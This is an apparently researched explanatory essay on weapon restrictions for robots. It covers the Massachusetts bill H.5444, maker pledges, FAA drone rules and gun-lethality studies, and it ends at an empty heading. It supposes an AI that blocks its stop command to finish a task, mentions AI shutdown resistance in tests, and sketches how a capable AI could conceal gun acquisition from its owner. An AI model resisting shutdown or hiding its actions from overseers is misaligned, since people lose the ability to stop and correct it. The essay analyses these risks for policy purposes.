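# Can keeping weapons away from robots stop autonomous machines from harming people?

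## What the proposal is and which harms it is meant to prevent

A weapon restriction is any rule or design that keeps robots from carrying, reaching or commanding weapons. People outside robotics often ask why, if we fear robots, we don't simply refuse to give them guns. KERO's *Massachusetts lawmakers want to keep guns out of the hands of robots*, a local television story, covers an early bill of this kind. The idea is appealing because making a machine behave well is a hard technical problem, whereas a manufacturer, a buyer or a legislature can apparently get the same safety by keeping weapons off it.

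In the United States, much of the pressure for such a rule comes from worry about the police. Guariglia (2026), who writes for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), says in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protect Americans from police forces that decide to use armed drones and robots. EFF wants cities not to buy weaponized machines, and it also wants multi-purpose drones and robots "restricted from causing harm". The second request is harder to meet, because a city can decline to buy an armed robot, but keeping an unarmed one from causing harm requires someone to control what it does.

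### What counts as a robot, and what counts as a weapon

A robot is a machine, such as a drone or a self-driving car, that senses its surroundings and moves itself or objects under computer control. The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2021) has a narrower definition, under which a robot must have some degree of autonomy and an arm that a person steers entirely from a distance is only a "robotic device". The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, a 2026 proposal against armed robots, uses "robotic device" more broadly, for any machine that moves at a distance from its operator, whether it follows commands or reacts to sensor data. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about weapons, because a bullet does the same damage whether the machine that fires it is remote-controlled or autonomous.

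An autonomous robot chooses its own actions within a task, without a person directing each one. The same robot can be autonomous for one task and remote-controlled for another. The company 1X has taken pre-orders at $20,000 for NEO, a general-purpose humanoid robot, meaning one sold for many tasks. Merritt (2026) described NEO as able to unload a dishwasher, water plants and answer questions through a built-in large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. But when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2026), and for a complicated job such as vacuuming, the owner has to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset take over its body and cameras.

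A weapon is a device designed to injure or kill, such as a gun or a bomb. The Massachusetts definition is somewhat wider. It also covers devices designed to threaten or incapacitate, and it lists chemical irritants and weaponized lasers alongside firearms and explosives. Both definitions depend on what the device was designed to do. A kitchen knife or a car can kill, but its maker designed it for something else, so it is a tool that a person or a robot can use as a weapon.

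This leaves some cases unclear. Mantell (2026), a lawyer who summarized the Massachusetts bill, mentions that people in the United States are selling robots equipped with flamethrowers. A seller who advertises the flamethrower for burning brush could argue that it is a garden tool. Defining a weapon as anything that can hurt someone would cover the flamethrower, but it would also turn a ban on weapons for robots into a ban on most robots, since a moving steel arm can hurt someone.

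### Carrying, reaching and commanding

"Don't give robots guns" could mean at least three things, and they call for different rules.

Taken literally, the proposal is that nobody may mount a weapon on a robot. Massachusetts bill H.5444, formally *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, would make it a crime to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot with a weapon mounted on it, with up to five years in prison for a first offence. Six robot makers promised much the same about their own general-purpose products in 2022, in a letter printed in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*. A separate clause of the bill bans using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain someone, so the drafters evidently did not think a ban on weapons would be enough by itself. The bill had not become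 law by 16 July 2026, when the Massachusetts Legislature's status page showed it with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means.

A robot with hands can pick up a weapon, so a stricter rule than a ban on mounting weapons would keep them out of its reach. People can do this by clearing the room, or the maker can design the robot not to pick certain things up. 1X has taken the second approach with NEO. According to *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop*, an Artificial Corner blog post on home robots, the company has built several layers of safety systems to keep NEO from picking up anything heavy, hot or sharp, which includes household items such as bread knives and hot saucepans. The blogger does not doubt 1X's systems in particular, but adds that technology products never have zero risk of failure. Compliance is also harder to inspect than with a ban on mounting, because an inspector can see a gun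 on a robot's back, but the objects within its reach change whenever somebody opens a drawer.

A machine with no hands, or AI software with no body, could also do enormous damage if it could command a missile or an armed drone located elsewhere. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a ban on military use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon to its draft of the annual US defence bill. The draft's passage through Congress was uncertain. It also left out a ban on AI in nuclear *targeting*, which Senator Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, so it would apparently let an AI system help choose a warhead's target as long as people decided whether to launch it.

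All of these restrictions conflict with the use of autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Mathis (2026) reported in *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’* that the United Nations is considering limits on these systems. A weapon restriction with no military exception would ban them entirely.

### Accident, misuse and loss of control

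People who fear robots do not all fear the same event, and a rule that helps with one may be irrelevant to another.

An accident is harm that the operator did not intend and the machine was not instructed to cause. Artificial Corner lists an incident in which nobody wanted to hurt anyone, but a robot mistook a man for a box and performed an ordinary task on him.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately does with a robot, either their own or one they have taken over. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) recounts how police in Dallas used a robot to set off explosives during a standoff with a sniper in 2016, becoming the first police force to kill a suspect with a robot. Calling this misuse doesn't judge the officers, whose actions many people would defend. It means only that people chose the harm and used a robot to do it. Mantell reports that people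 have mounted machine guns on robot dogs, which raises the same worry about private owners.

Loss of control means an AI system pursues aims its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. Suppose an AI system that runs a fleet of warehouse robots has the goal of clearing a backlog. It blocks the stop command because stopping would leave the backlog in place, and the robots keep driving while people are on the warehouse floor. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some tests, though *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether such results support predictions of catastrophe.

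Whichever of these happens, somebody gets hurt only if there is a harmful action, a means of injuring, and an opportunity, meaning a person within range and nothing in the way. In Dallas, the action was the detonation that the officers ordered, the means was the explosive, and the opportunity came from the robot's ability to get close to an armed man. Most safety measures address the action or the opportunity. Better software makes a harmful movement less likely, and a fence around a factory robot keeps people out of its range. A weapon restriction addresses only the means, and only those designed as weapons. How much it can reduce any one kind of harm therefore depends on how often a weapon causes that harm.

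### From a request to a movement

Some forms of the restriction rely on the robot's own software, which in a present-day robot works roughly as follows. Suppose an owner asks a household robot to put a mug in the dishwasher. An AI model works out from the words and camera images that the robot must find the mug, grasp it, carry it over and set it on the rack. A planner turns each step into a path and speed for the arm. (The draft vocabulary in ISO (2025) uses "trajectory planning" for working out how the joints should move between one commanded position and the next.) Many times a second, motor controllers compare each joint's actual position with its intended one and adjust the power to correct any difference. Safety-rated functions are limits and stops that engineers build and test to a stated reliability and keep separate from the ordinary control program. One might cut power when somebody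 hits the emergency button, and another might hold the arm below a fixed speed even if the planner sets a higher one. In some newer robots, a single vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into movements, replacing both the separate AI model and the planner.

Older factory robots had less at the top of this stack. A person wrote what ISO calls a task program, a set of instructions for one specific job, and the robot repeated it, so the programmer knew in advance what the robot would grip. With an AI model in charge, a sentence from the owner replaces much of that program, and the model picks the object. This matters for a rule about reach because a robot has to recognize a knife to refuse it, and in most designs only the AI model identifies objects. The lower layers work with speed, force and position, which can be identical for a knife and a wooden spoon.

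The other protections Artificial Corner lists for NEO are mostly lower-level: soft materials, a cap on motor force, collision sensors, and software limits on speed in tight spaces. Whether a software speed limit is safety-rated depends on how the maker has built and tested it. A ban on mounted guns needs none of these layers, since an inspector can enforce it without touching the software.

### What would make the rule workable

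To be workable, a weapon restriction must be enforceable by authorities or makers, reduce deaths or injuries even after counting harm done with substitutes for the restricted weapons, and leave robots acceptably useful.

How easy the proposal is to enforce depends on what an inspector would have to examine. An inspector can find mounted weapons by looking at the robot itself, which is fairly easy when a company sells the robots and much harder when an individual attaches a gun at home. Robert Playter, then chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told Axios in 2022 that his worry was these makeshift efforts. To keep a robot from using weapons within its reach, someone would have to test its software or control the rooms it works in. To keep it from commanding distant weapons, inspectors would have to examine military networks and procedures that outsiders rarely see.

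Substitution means turning to another means of harm when one is denied, and it can reduce the number of lives a ban saves. Suppose that without a ban, 100 attackers a year would each use an armed robot to kill one person, and that a ban stops 80 of them from arming a robot. If half of those 80 switch to a method that works half the time, they kill 20 people and the ban saves 60 lives. If all 80 switch to an equally deadly method, the ban saves no lives. The other method need not involve a robot, since a person who cannot mount a gun on a machine can still fire it by hand.

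The three routes to harm differ in how likely a withheld weapon is to be replaced by some other means. Nobody intends an accident, so nobody looks for a replacement, and any weapon-related accident that the rule prevents is a clear gain. People who intend harm may well look for one. With loss of control, the likelihood depends on what the AI system can do, and a system capable enough to defeat its operators might also be capable enough to find another means.

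A ban on armed robots can also rule out useful ones. In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature unanimously approved a bill against armed robots, Assembly Bill 2681, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill had no exception for law enforcement, and Police Magazine quoted his objection that police sometimes use remotely operated robots with less-lethal force to drive armed suspects out from behind barricades or to protect officers from them. A Massachusetts bill includes exceptions meant to avoid that loss. It exempts the Defense Department, the National Guard and defence contractors, and it lets police use armed robots to dispose of bombs, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Exceptions like these make the rule easier to live with, but they also keep armed robots in use, so people can still be harmed by accident or with a stolen robot.

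## How much danger a weapon adds, and what denying it can save

The argument for keeping weapons off robots depends on how much deadlier a weapon makes an attack or a mistake that would have happened anyway.

### What a gun or a bomb adds

A weapon most obviously adds range. An unarmed robot has to reach a person before it can hurt them. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second takes almost seven seconds to cross ten metres, long enough for the person to leave, shut a door or press the emergency stop. A pistol bullet at 350 metres per second covers the same distance in about three hundredths of a second, too fast for anybody to react.

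A bullet also concentrates its energy. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so an 8-gram bullet at 350 metres per second carries about 490 joules, about the same as a 60-kilogram robot running at 4 metres per second. A collision with the robot can still injure a person badly, but it spreads the energy over a large part of the body, while the bullet's energy goes through less than a square centimetre of skin and into the organs behind it.

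Guns and bombs also let one attacker hurt many people before anyone can respond. American criminals moved from revolvers to semi-automatic pistols in the 1980s and early 1990s. *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury* (Braga and Cook, 2018) reports that the newer guns were more powerful and let a shooter fire many rounds quickly, which made multiple wounds more likely. An explosive needs little aiming and hits everyone nearby at once.

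These properties matter in accidents too. Suppose a security robot's software mistakes a man carrying a broom for an armed intruder. An unarmed robot might drive up to him, and he or a supervisor would have time to see that something was wrong. An armed robot that made the same mistake and fired could kill him from fifty metres away, before he knew it was there.

Hospital records give a rough idea of how much deadlier some weapons are than others. Barry, Crealey and colleagues (2022), in *Hospital Costs and Fatality Rates of Traumatic Assaults by Mechanism*, estimated how often American hospital patients died after assaults between 2016 and 2018. The rate was 15.3% for firearms, 1.05% for sharp objects, 0.05% for blunt objects and 0.01% for bodily force without a weapon. A gunshot patient was therefore about fifteen times as likely to die as a stabbing patient.

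Some of that gap may come from the attackers' intentions, because people who mean to kill might choose guns more often than people who only want to win a fight. Researchers can't assign weapons to attackers at random, so they have looked for cases in which the weapons differed but the intentions were probably similar.

### Guns and knives in Chicago

The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang argued in 1958 that taking away the gun would prevent few killings, because the attacker would pick another weapon. A decade later, Zimring tested this against Chicago police records in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?*

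Zimring first asked whether most killers had set out to kill. In 1967, 82% of the city's homicides grew out of altercations, such as domestic fights and arguments about money. A friend, acquaintance, partner or relative killed about two thirds of the victims, and in 54% of cases the police noted that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. Only 30% of the people who died in shootings had more than one gunshot wound, although most guns hold several rounds. He inferred that many killers had no fixed plan to kill. A bar fight usually ends once somebody is badly hurt, and whether that person lives may depend on the weapon used.

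From 1965 to 1967, the police recorded 16,127 non-fatal knife attacks and 391 knife killings, compared with 5,583 non-fatal gun attacks and 777 gun killings. Gun attacks were roughly five times as likely to end in death, at 12.2% compared with about 2.4% for knife attacks.

The knife attackers seem to have been at least as intent on serious harm as the gun attackers. Zimring checked this by comparing where the wounds were in a four-week sample of 366 knife attacks and 247 gun attacks. Knife attackers wounded the victim's head, neck, chest, back, abdomen or shoulders in 70% of attacks, and gun attackers did so in 56%. When he added the attacks that left several wounds elsewhere on the body, the figures rose to about 77% and 60%. He also tried the assumption least favourable to his own view, counting every gun attack as serious but only those knife attacks that left a puncture wound in a vital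 area. Guns still killed two and a half times as often per attack.

Police records miss many attacks. Zimring thought that, if anything, this made the gap in deadliness between guns and knives look smaller than it was, because people are more likely to report an attack that seems serious to them. If the police heard about a smaller share of knife attacks, the true death rate for knives was even lower than the recorded one.

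He cautioned that the five-to-one ratio does not imply that removing guns would save four fifths of their victims, because some killers are single-minded and he could not tell how many. He wrote that a gangland assassin without a gun would turn to something like dynamite. He said the effect of eliminating guns would be "quite substantial", admitted that the phrase was a hedge, and added that he could conclude no more from his data.

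The magazine Reason (1977) also raised a cultural objection, suggesting that Americans may use knives less effectively because they hesitate to rely on a weapon their culture does not consider the best. If that is right, part of the gap comes from the people using the knives, and someone without that hesitation would kill more often with one.

### Gun calibre in Boston

Comparing guns of different calibres avoids some of these problems. Calibre is roughly the diameter of the bullet, and larger bullets tend to do more damage. If calibre is unrelated to how badly the shooter wants the victim dead, the difference in death rates between calibres is close to what an experiment would find.

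Braga and Cook used Boston police files on criminal shootings from 2010 to 2014 to compare 220 people who died with a random sample of 291 who survived. They could establish the calibre in 367 of the 511 cases. Compared with small-calibre guns such as the .22, medium-calibre guns such as the 9 mm multiplied the odds of death by about 2.3, and large-calibre guns such as the .45 multiplied them by about 4.5. Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so they rise faster than the chance of dying itself. If one in ten victims of small-calibre shootings died, the ratios would imply about one in five for medium calibres and one in three for large ones.

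Braga and Cook found no statistically significant relationship between calibre and the circumstances of the shooting, the number of shots, or the number and location of the wounds. That makes it less likely that the more determined shooters had larger-calibre guns. They also simulated replacing every medium- and large-calibre gun with a small-calibre one, with everything else about the shootings unchanged, and got 39.5% fewer gun homicides.

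The main weakness is that shooters chose their own guns. Those with large-calibre weapons might have been more skilled or more determined in ways that wounds don't reveal. The police also failed to establish the calibre in 37% of the non-fatal cases but only 17% of the fatal ones, and the data come from only one city, Boston. In Northeastern University's *New study on firearm caliber questions the notion*, Cook says the researchers are not claiming that calibre matters more than intent.

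Research on school shootings also suggests that the weapon itself adds danger. Klein, Schnell and colleagues (2025) studied 329 shootings at American schools between 1990 and 2016 and found that both the weapon's lethality and the shooter's intent affected deaths (*Examining the effects of firearm lethality and aggressors' intentions to kill*). Klein's *Beyond Intent* explains that a higher-calibre gun raised the chance of a death even after the researchers controlled for the shooter's background and motive.

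### Whether guns change the number of attacks

The Chicago and Boston figures are deaths per attack or per shooting. Total deaths also depend on the number of attacks, and guns might change that number.

*Effects of Weaponry on Human Violence* (Kleck and McElrath, 1991) uses crime surveys and FBI homicide reports to examine three stages of a hostile encounter: whether a threat becomes an attack, whether the attack injures the victim, and whether the victim dies of the injury. People with guns or knives were less likely to attack. When people with guns did attack, they were less likely to injure anyone, but the wounds they inflicted were more often fatal. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the net effect of guns on the victim's chance of dying was very close to zero. One explanation is that a robber with a gun rarely has to use it because the threat is enough. Kleck and Hogan object to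 Zimring's work on similar grounds, since they think he assumes a weapon's power can only increase violence.

Wells, in *The Situational Role of Firearms in Violent Encounters*, got a different result for the first stage. With intentions held constant, having a gun made a person *more* likely to attack. Wells interviewed male prisoners about violent incidents and asked what they had intended, which earlier studies had mostly had to guess. Like Kleck and McElrath, he found that in the later stages, gun attacks injured fewer victims but injured them more severely. Prisoners may misremember or misreport what they intended, so his study doesn't settle the matter.

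The disagreement matters less for robots than for gun control. If a gun prevents attacks, it's because somebody sees it and gives in, and a robot that fires by mistake gives nobody the chance to do that. The argument that guns deter attacks is stronger for police robots, because a suspect might surrender to an armed machine but not to an unarmed one. Even so, it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that gun wounds are deadlier.

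### From people to machines

All this research is about human attackers, so using it to predict what robots would do relies on an analogy that could fail in several ways.

One is intent. *Firearms and Violence*, a later review, concludes that guns raise the death rate particularly when the attacker is not determined to kill. But a person who bolts a gun to a robot and sends it after someone has planned the killing, and is more like Zimring's gangland assassin than a man in a bar fight. An AI system that its operators had lost control of might be just as persistent. In both cases, a weapon restriction would probably save fewer lives than one would expect from the five-to-one ratio. The analogy fits accidents better, because nobody is trying to kill and will look for another way if the robot is unarmed, although a faulty program can repeat a harmful movement until someone cuts the power.

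The danger also depends on the robot's body. An unarmed person rarely kills anyone, but unarmed robots range from toys to self-driving cars, so no single fatality rate could describe them all. There have also been too few robot attacks to calculate a rate from records.

Zimring distinguished between the substitute weapons that people *could* use and those they probably *would* use. Cars, poison and petrol were within reach of most people in Chicago, but the police recorded very few killings with them, and he thought an angry person was unlikely to think of them. Software that searches through many possible plans might find them, and it would not have the reluctance that Reason attributed to Americans with knives. But present-day robots are often clumsy, and a humanoid that needs a remote operator to vacuum would probably handle a knife less well than an angry person.

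A gun may also add less for an attacker who already has a robot. Guns appeal to attackers partly because they can stay out of the victim's reach, whereas with a knife they have to come close and risk getting hurt. An attacker who operates a robot by remote control is out of reach whatever the robot is holding.

### If some attackers get weapons anyway

A restriction that works imperfectly can still save lives, and some simple arithmetic shows how many. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are 100 attempted attacks, of which 20% are fatal if the attacker has a weapon and 4% if not. The ratio is the one Zimring found for guns and knives, but nobody has measured either figure for robots. If a share *s* of the attackers obtain weapons in spite of the restriction, then

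deaths = 100 × [0.20*s* + 0.04(1 − *s*)]

If the restriction works perfectly (*s* = 0), there are 4 deaths. If half the attackers get weapons, there are 12, and if all of them do, there are 20, the same as with no restriction.

The formula simplifies to 4 + 16*s*, so keeping a weapon from one of the hundred attackers saves 0.16 lives on average. People disagree most about this 0.16, which is the difference between the two fatality rates. If the substitute killed in 18% of attacks, nearly as often as the weapon, even a perfect restriction would save only 2 lives out of 20.

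Experts on human violence disagree by about this much. Morral, Schell and Tankard surveyed gun policy specialists for RAND, an American research organization, in *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (2018, revised 2021). They asked what would happen to the overall homicide rate if a policy reduced gun homicides. Among experts who favoured permissive gun laws, the median answer in the 2018 edition, as quoted by Braga and Cook, was that 90% of the prevented gun homicides would happen by other means. Among those who favoured restrictive laws, it was 20%. In the example above, where a perfect restriction prevents 20 killings with weapons, the first group would expect 18 people to die anyway and the second group 4. Zimring's and Braga and Cook's results make 90% hard to believe for ordinary assaults, but it might not be far off for a planned attack with a robot.

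The formula also holds the number of attacks fixed. If a ban somehow led to more attacks, there would have to be five times as many unarmed ones (500 at 4%) before the ban caused as many deaths as it prevented. For accidents, *s* should be very low. The main exceptions would be robots that somebody had armed illegally or that picked up a weapon by mistake.

### What delay is worth

An unarmed robot is safer than one with a gun already mounted on it, because it has to do more before it can shoot anybody, and someone might notice and stop it along the way. This holds even if a robot able to fire a gun can also acquire one, which is a common objection to the proposal and may well be true of a capable humanoid.

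Delay seems to save lives when the attackers are human. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reports moderate evidence that waiting periods for buying a gun reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. Total homicides include killings with other weapons, so substitution apparently did not cancel the benefit. RAND's latest review, from 2026, seems to retain the finding. The Second Amendment Foundation's *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, a hostile summary by a gun-rights group, lists it among that edition's results. Presumably a waiting period works largely because people calm down. Software doesn't get angry, and a harmful plan can be unchanged after three days. Delaying a machine helps mostly because someone might discover the plan in the meantime.

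Suppose an AI system running a household robot plans to shoot someone. The robot must find out where the owner keeps a gun, leave the room it is supposed to be cleaning, open the cabinet, load the gun and carry it to the victim. If people have a 20% chance of noticing each of these five steps, and the chances are independent, the probability that they notice none is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the chance of noticing each step is only 5%, that probability rises to about 77%.

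These results give values of *s* for the earlier formula. If a third of the attackers get a weapon, there are about 9 deaths per 100 attempts. If 77% do, there are about 16, compared with 20 if the robots are armed from the start. These figures assume that a robot that fails to get a gun attacks without one. If people switch the robot off as soon as they notice what it is doing, the delay saves slightly more lives.

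The steps may not be independent, however. Suppose a single camera watches all five, has a 20% chance of working on a given day, and catches everything when it works. Each step still has a 20% chance of detection, but now 80% of attempts go unnoticed, and the five steps give no more protection than one. Something similar happens if the same inattentive owner is the only person watching. Dependence can also help, because an owner who finds the robot in the wrong room may watch it more closely afterwards.

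Noticing an attempt is only useful if somebody then stops the robot and finds out what went wrong. If the owner just sends it back to the kitchen, it can try again. If each attempt independently has a 33% chance of going unnoticed, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of three will.

A more capable AI system would probably be harder to catch at each step. It could wait until the house was empty or open the cabinet while dusting it, and it might learn which actions made the owner suspicious. If this cut the chance of detection from 20% to 5% per step, the plan would need about 22 steps instead of five to give people the same overall chance of noticing. At 1% per step, 95% of five-step attempts would go unnoticed. The delay argument is therefore strongest for systems of limited ability. Delay would help very little against a future AI that could get weapons regardless of what people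 did.

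## How companies and laws keep weapons off robots

How many lives a weapon restriction saves depends partly on how many people arm robots anyway. In the United States, keeping that number low has so far been mostly up to robot manufacturers, because legislators have proposed far more rules than they have passed.

### What six manufacturers promised

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". In the text that Axios printed, the companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for them, and not to support others in doing so. They also said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponization.

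The letter does not define a weapon, so a signatory could fit a robot with a pepper-spray nozzle and claim that it had not armed it. The promise covers only general-purpose robots, which apparently leaves a signatory free to design a special model for an army. The companies added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Those presumably include the armed drones that armies already fly, but it is unclear whether a signatory could help a police force arm a new kind of robot. The letter also sets up no inspections or penalties, so a company that broke its promise would mainly risk its reputation.

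Reputation may matter a good deal in whether a company arms its robots. One reason the signatories gave was that armed robots would damage public trust, and a company hoping to sell robots to warehouses and families has an interest in keeping people from associating them with guns. A company that sells mainly to armies has the opposite interest. The Florida branch of the American Civil Liberties Union points to Ghost Robotics, which built a robot dog carrying a rifle and marketed it to the military. Ghost Robotics is not one of the six signatories.

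Companies can also change their minds. Skydio sells drones to many American police forces, and people inside and outside the company believed that it would stop the military from arming its drones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, a reprint of an EFF article from June 2026, quotes Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, saying that the company had got this wrong. He called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seem bad to them. Bry was answering a question about the military and did not say that Skydio would arm police drones. EFF worries that if he changed his mind about that too, hardly any law would stop him.

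### What a maker can do about a customer

Terms of sale are firmer than a public promise because the buyer has to agree to them. Boston Dynamics' terms prohibit any attempt to weaponize its robots, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). American police forces that buy Spot, the company's four-legged robot, must also adopt and publish a policy on how they will use it before they start.

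The consequences for a customer who breaks the terms are less clear. Boston Dynamics says it will take "appropriate measures" if people use its products for harm, but did not answer when reporters asked what those measures were. The ACLU of Florida mentions a maker, apparently Boston Dynamics, that said it would revoke the licence of any customer who armed its robots.

Losing the licence could be a serious problem for a police force or a factory. A robot depends on software that the maker owns, and the maker can also refuse updates, repairs and spare parts. Over a year or two, this could put a whole fleet out of service. But it is little threat to somebody who needs the robot to work for only one afternoon.

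A maker could go further and design a robot that stops working when its licence ends. The robot would have to contact the maker's servers regularly, and an owner who planned to arm it could try to keep it offline. Honest customers may also not want a robot that somebody else can switch off, particularly if a hacker might learn to do it.

It is also difficult to build a robot that detects a gun on its own back. Robot dogs carry cameras and other equipment there, and a four-kilogram rifle puts about the same load on the leg motors as four kilograms of cameras. A motion sensor might pick up the recoil, but only after the first shot.

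That leaves the customer review, in which the maker asks what a buyer wants the robot for. This probably catches people who are open about their plans, but it does not catch those who lie or buy the robot second-hand.

Open Robotics has even less control than the other signatories because it gives away its main products, including ROS, free software that engineers use to build many kinds of robots. The organization admits in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* that its permissive licences make it difficult, if not impossible, to limit the use of its technology in weapons. It can withhold only its own expertise and labour from such projects.

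### Guns on robot dogs

People had already armed robots from some of these companies before the letter appeared. Crowe (2022), in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, describes viral videos from the preceding months that showed high-powered guns strapped to legged robots, and in some cases explained how to do it. He reports that some of the robots came from companies that signed the letter, but doesn't name them. The videos show that a buyer could arm a signatory's robot without the company's help. They aren't evidence that anyone broke a promise, because they came before the letter.

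Americans have continued to arm robots since then, but Mantell's article mentions flamethrower robots and armed robot dogs without naming their makers. Unitree's robots have also appeared in reports of military use.

Such reports are a poor test of whether the signatories have kept their word, because a photograph of an armed robot doesn't show whether its manufacturer helped to arm it. If an army buys a robot dog from a dealer and bolts a rifle to it without the manufacturer's knowledge, the manufacturer has kept its promise. It has broken that promise if its engineers helped to design the mount.

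The pledge may still do some good. As long as the six companies keep it, nobody can buy an armed robot from them, so people who want one have to arm it themselves or find someone who will. That probably deters buyers who lack the skill or patience, although a good instructional video makes the work easier.

### The federal rule for drones

American law forbids anyone to operate a drone equipped with a dangerous weapon without authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. The ban, in Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, carries a fine of up to $25,000 for each violation.

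The act takes its definition of a dangerous weapon from a law about federal buildings. The definition covers anything that a person uses to cause death or serious injury, or that could readily do so, except a pocket knife with a blade under two and a half inches. The object's intended purpose does not matter, so a kitchen knife taped to a drone would count. Pepper spray might not, since it rarely injures anyone seriously.

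The FAA cannot watch every drone flight, so it has to rely largely on complaints, police reports and videos that owners post. It also has no authority over robots on the ground, so section 363 does not apply to an owner who moves a gun from a drone to a wheeled robot.

A fine is unlikely to deter somebody planning a murder. Winchester News (2026) recounts two plots that supporters of the Massachusetts bill have cited. In November 2024, authorities caught a Tennessee man as he prepared to attack an energy substation with a drone carrying a bomb. In May 2026, an Arizona teenager received a prison sentence for planning to attack a Pride parade in Phoenix with an explosive attached to a drone. Both plots were serious crimes even without a special law on armed robots. In such cases, a special law would help mainly by letting the police act as soon as they found the armed machine, even if they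 could not yet prove what its owner meant to do with it.

### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts bill H.5444 would cover robots on the ground as well as in the air, and its penalties are much heavier. Under the text on the Massachusetts Legislature's website, a first offence would bring at least 18 months in custody, with no parole before then, and a fourth could bring 15 years. A 2023 version instead set fines of $5,000 to $25,000, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts.

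Prison is more likely than a fine to deter a hobbyist who wants a popular video and can treat $5,000 as the cost of making it. But the minimum sentence looks harsh for some of the minor cases the bill covers. Chemical irritants count as weapons under the bill, and any small drone counts as a robotic device, so a teenager who knowingly attached a can of pepper spray to a toy drone could face 18 months. The attorney general could grant waivers for education, entertainment or research into stopping armed robots, but the teenager, unlike a film studio, probably wouldn't know to apply for one.

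Other devices are hard to classify. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, spent about $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian company Icor Technology that can deploy smoke bombs, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). Smoke provides cover, but it can also leave someone coughing and unable to find the door, so a court might have to decide whether the maker designed the device to incapacitate. The bill generally wouldn't cover ordinary household tools, whatever a robot did with them.

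The bill sets up no inspections of private robots, so the police may learn that someone has armed one in a garage only from a neighbour or a video. Anyone harmed by a violation could also sue, and would recover their legal fees if they won. The right to sue matters most when the violator is a police force, because local prosecutors work with the police every day and may be reluctant to charge them.

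Robot makers have supported such a law from early on. Boston Dynamics said it had worked with the sponsors and civil rights advocates on the 2023 bill. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reports that a Boston Dynamics lawyer and representatives of two industry groups testified for a companion bill in the state Senate in July 2025. A law would bind people whom a maker's terms of sale cannot, such as second-hand buyers and rival companies that sell armed machines. It would also cost Boston Dynamics little, since the company has already given up the market for armed robots.

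The bill has moved slowly. Legislators have filed similar legislation in every session since 2017 (Athol Daily News, 2026), and the 2024 version lapsed at the end of that year (BillTrack50, 2024). On 20 May 2026 the Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 (Ron Mariano, *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills*, 2026). Mantell thought it would probably have to become law by 31 July, when the formal session ended, either alone or as part of a larger economic development bill. The Senate passed its economic development bill, which included new rules on AI safety, on 23 July (EIN Presswire, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026).

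The Massachusetts robot ban, H.5444, had apparently not become law by 30 November, when Guariglia published his claim that Americans have no legal protection from armed police robots. If it had, his claim would have been wrong about Massachusetts, because the bill limits police use as well as private use. This evidence is indirect, and Guariglia may have been imprecise.

### Bills that bind the police, and bills that leave them out

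Legislators seem to agree easily that private citizens should not own armed robots, but much less easily on whether police should. For example, Governor Newsom vetoed California's Assembly Bill 2681 in September 2024 because it had no exception for police.

Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York State proposal that applies only to civilians and a Montana bill that would bind everyone, including local police. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, called the New York proposal an "important step" but wanted more limits on how police use robots.

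New York City has a proposal that applies only to the police. It began as a fifteen-line bill in March 2021, described in Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended that bill as a model for other cities. Council member Jennifer Gutierrez revived the idea in 2026. According to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, her bill would ban the New York Police Department (NYPD) from attempting or threatening to use a robot armed with any weapon, and would ban any use of a robot that is likely to cause physical injury.

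The ban on injurious uses makes the definition of a weapon less important. Officers who sent an unarmed robot dog charging into someone at the top of a staircase would still break the rule. But the bill does not cover drones, which is a large gap because a drone can carry a weapon over a barricade or a crowd.

The NYPD already has a policy against arming its robots, and a police spokesperson told CBS News that they are unarmed, so the bill would change little at first. Its supporters want it because a police commissioner can rewrite a department policy without the council vote needed to change a city law. The law would still be awkward to enforce, since police officers would usually be the people best placed to notice a violation.

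### Dallas and San Francisco

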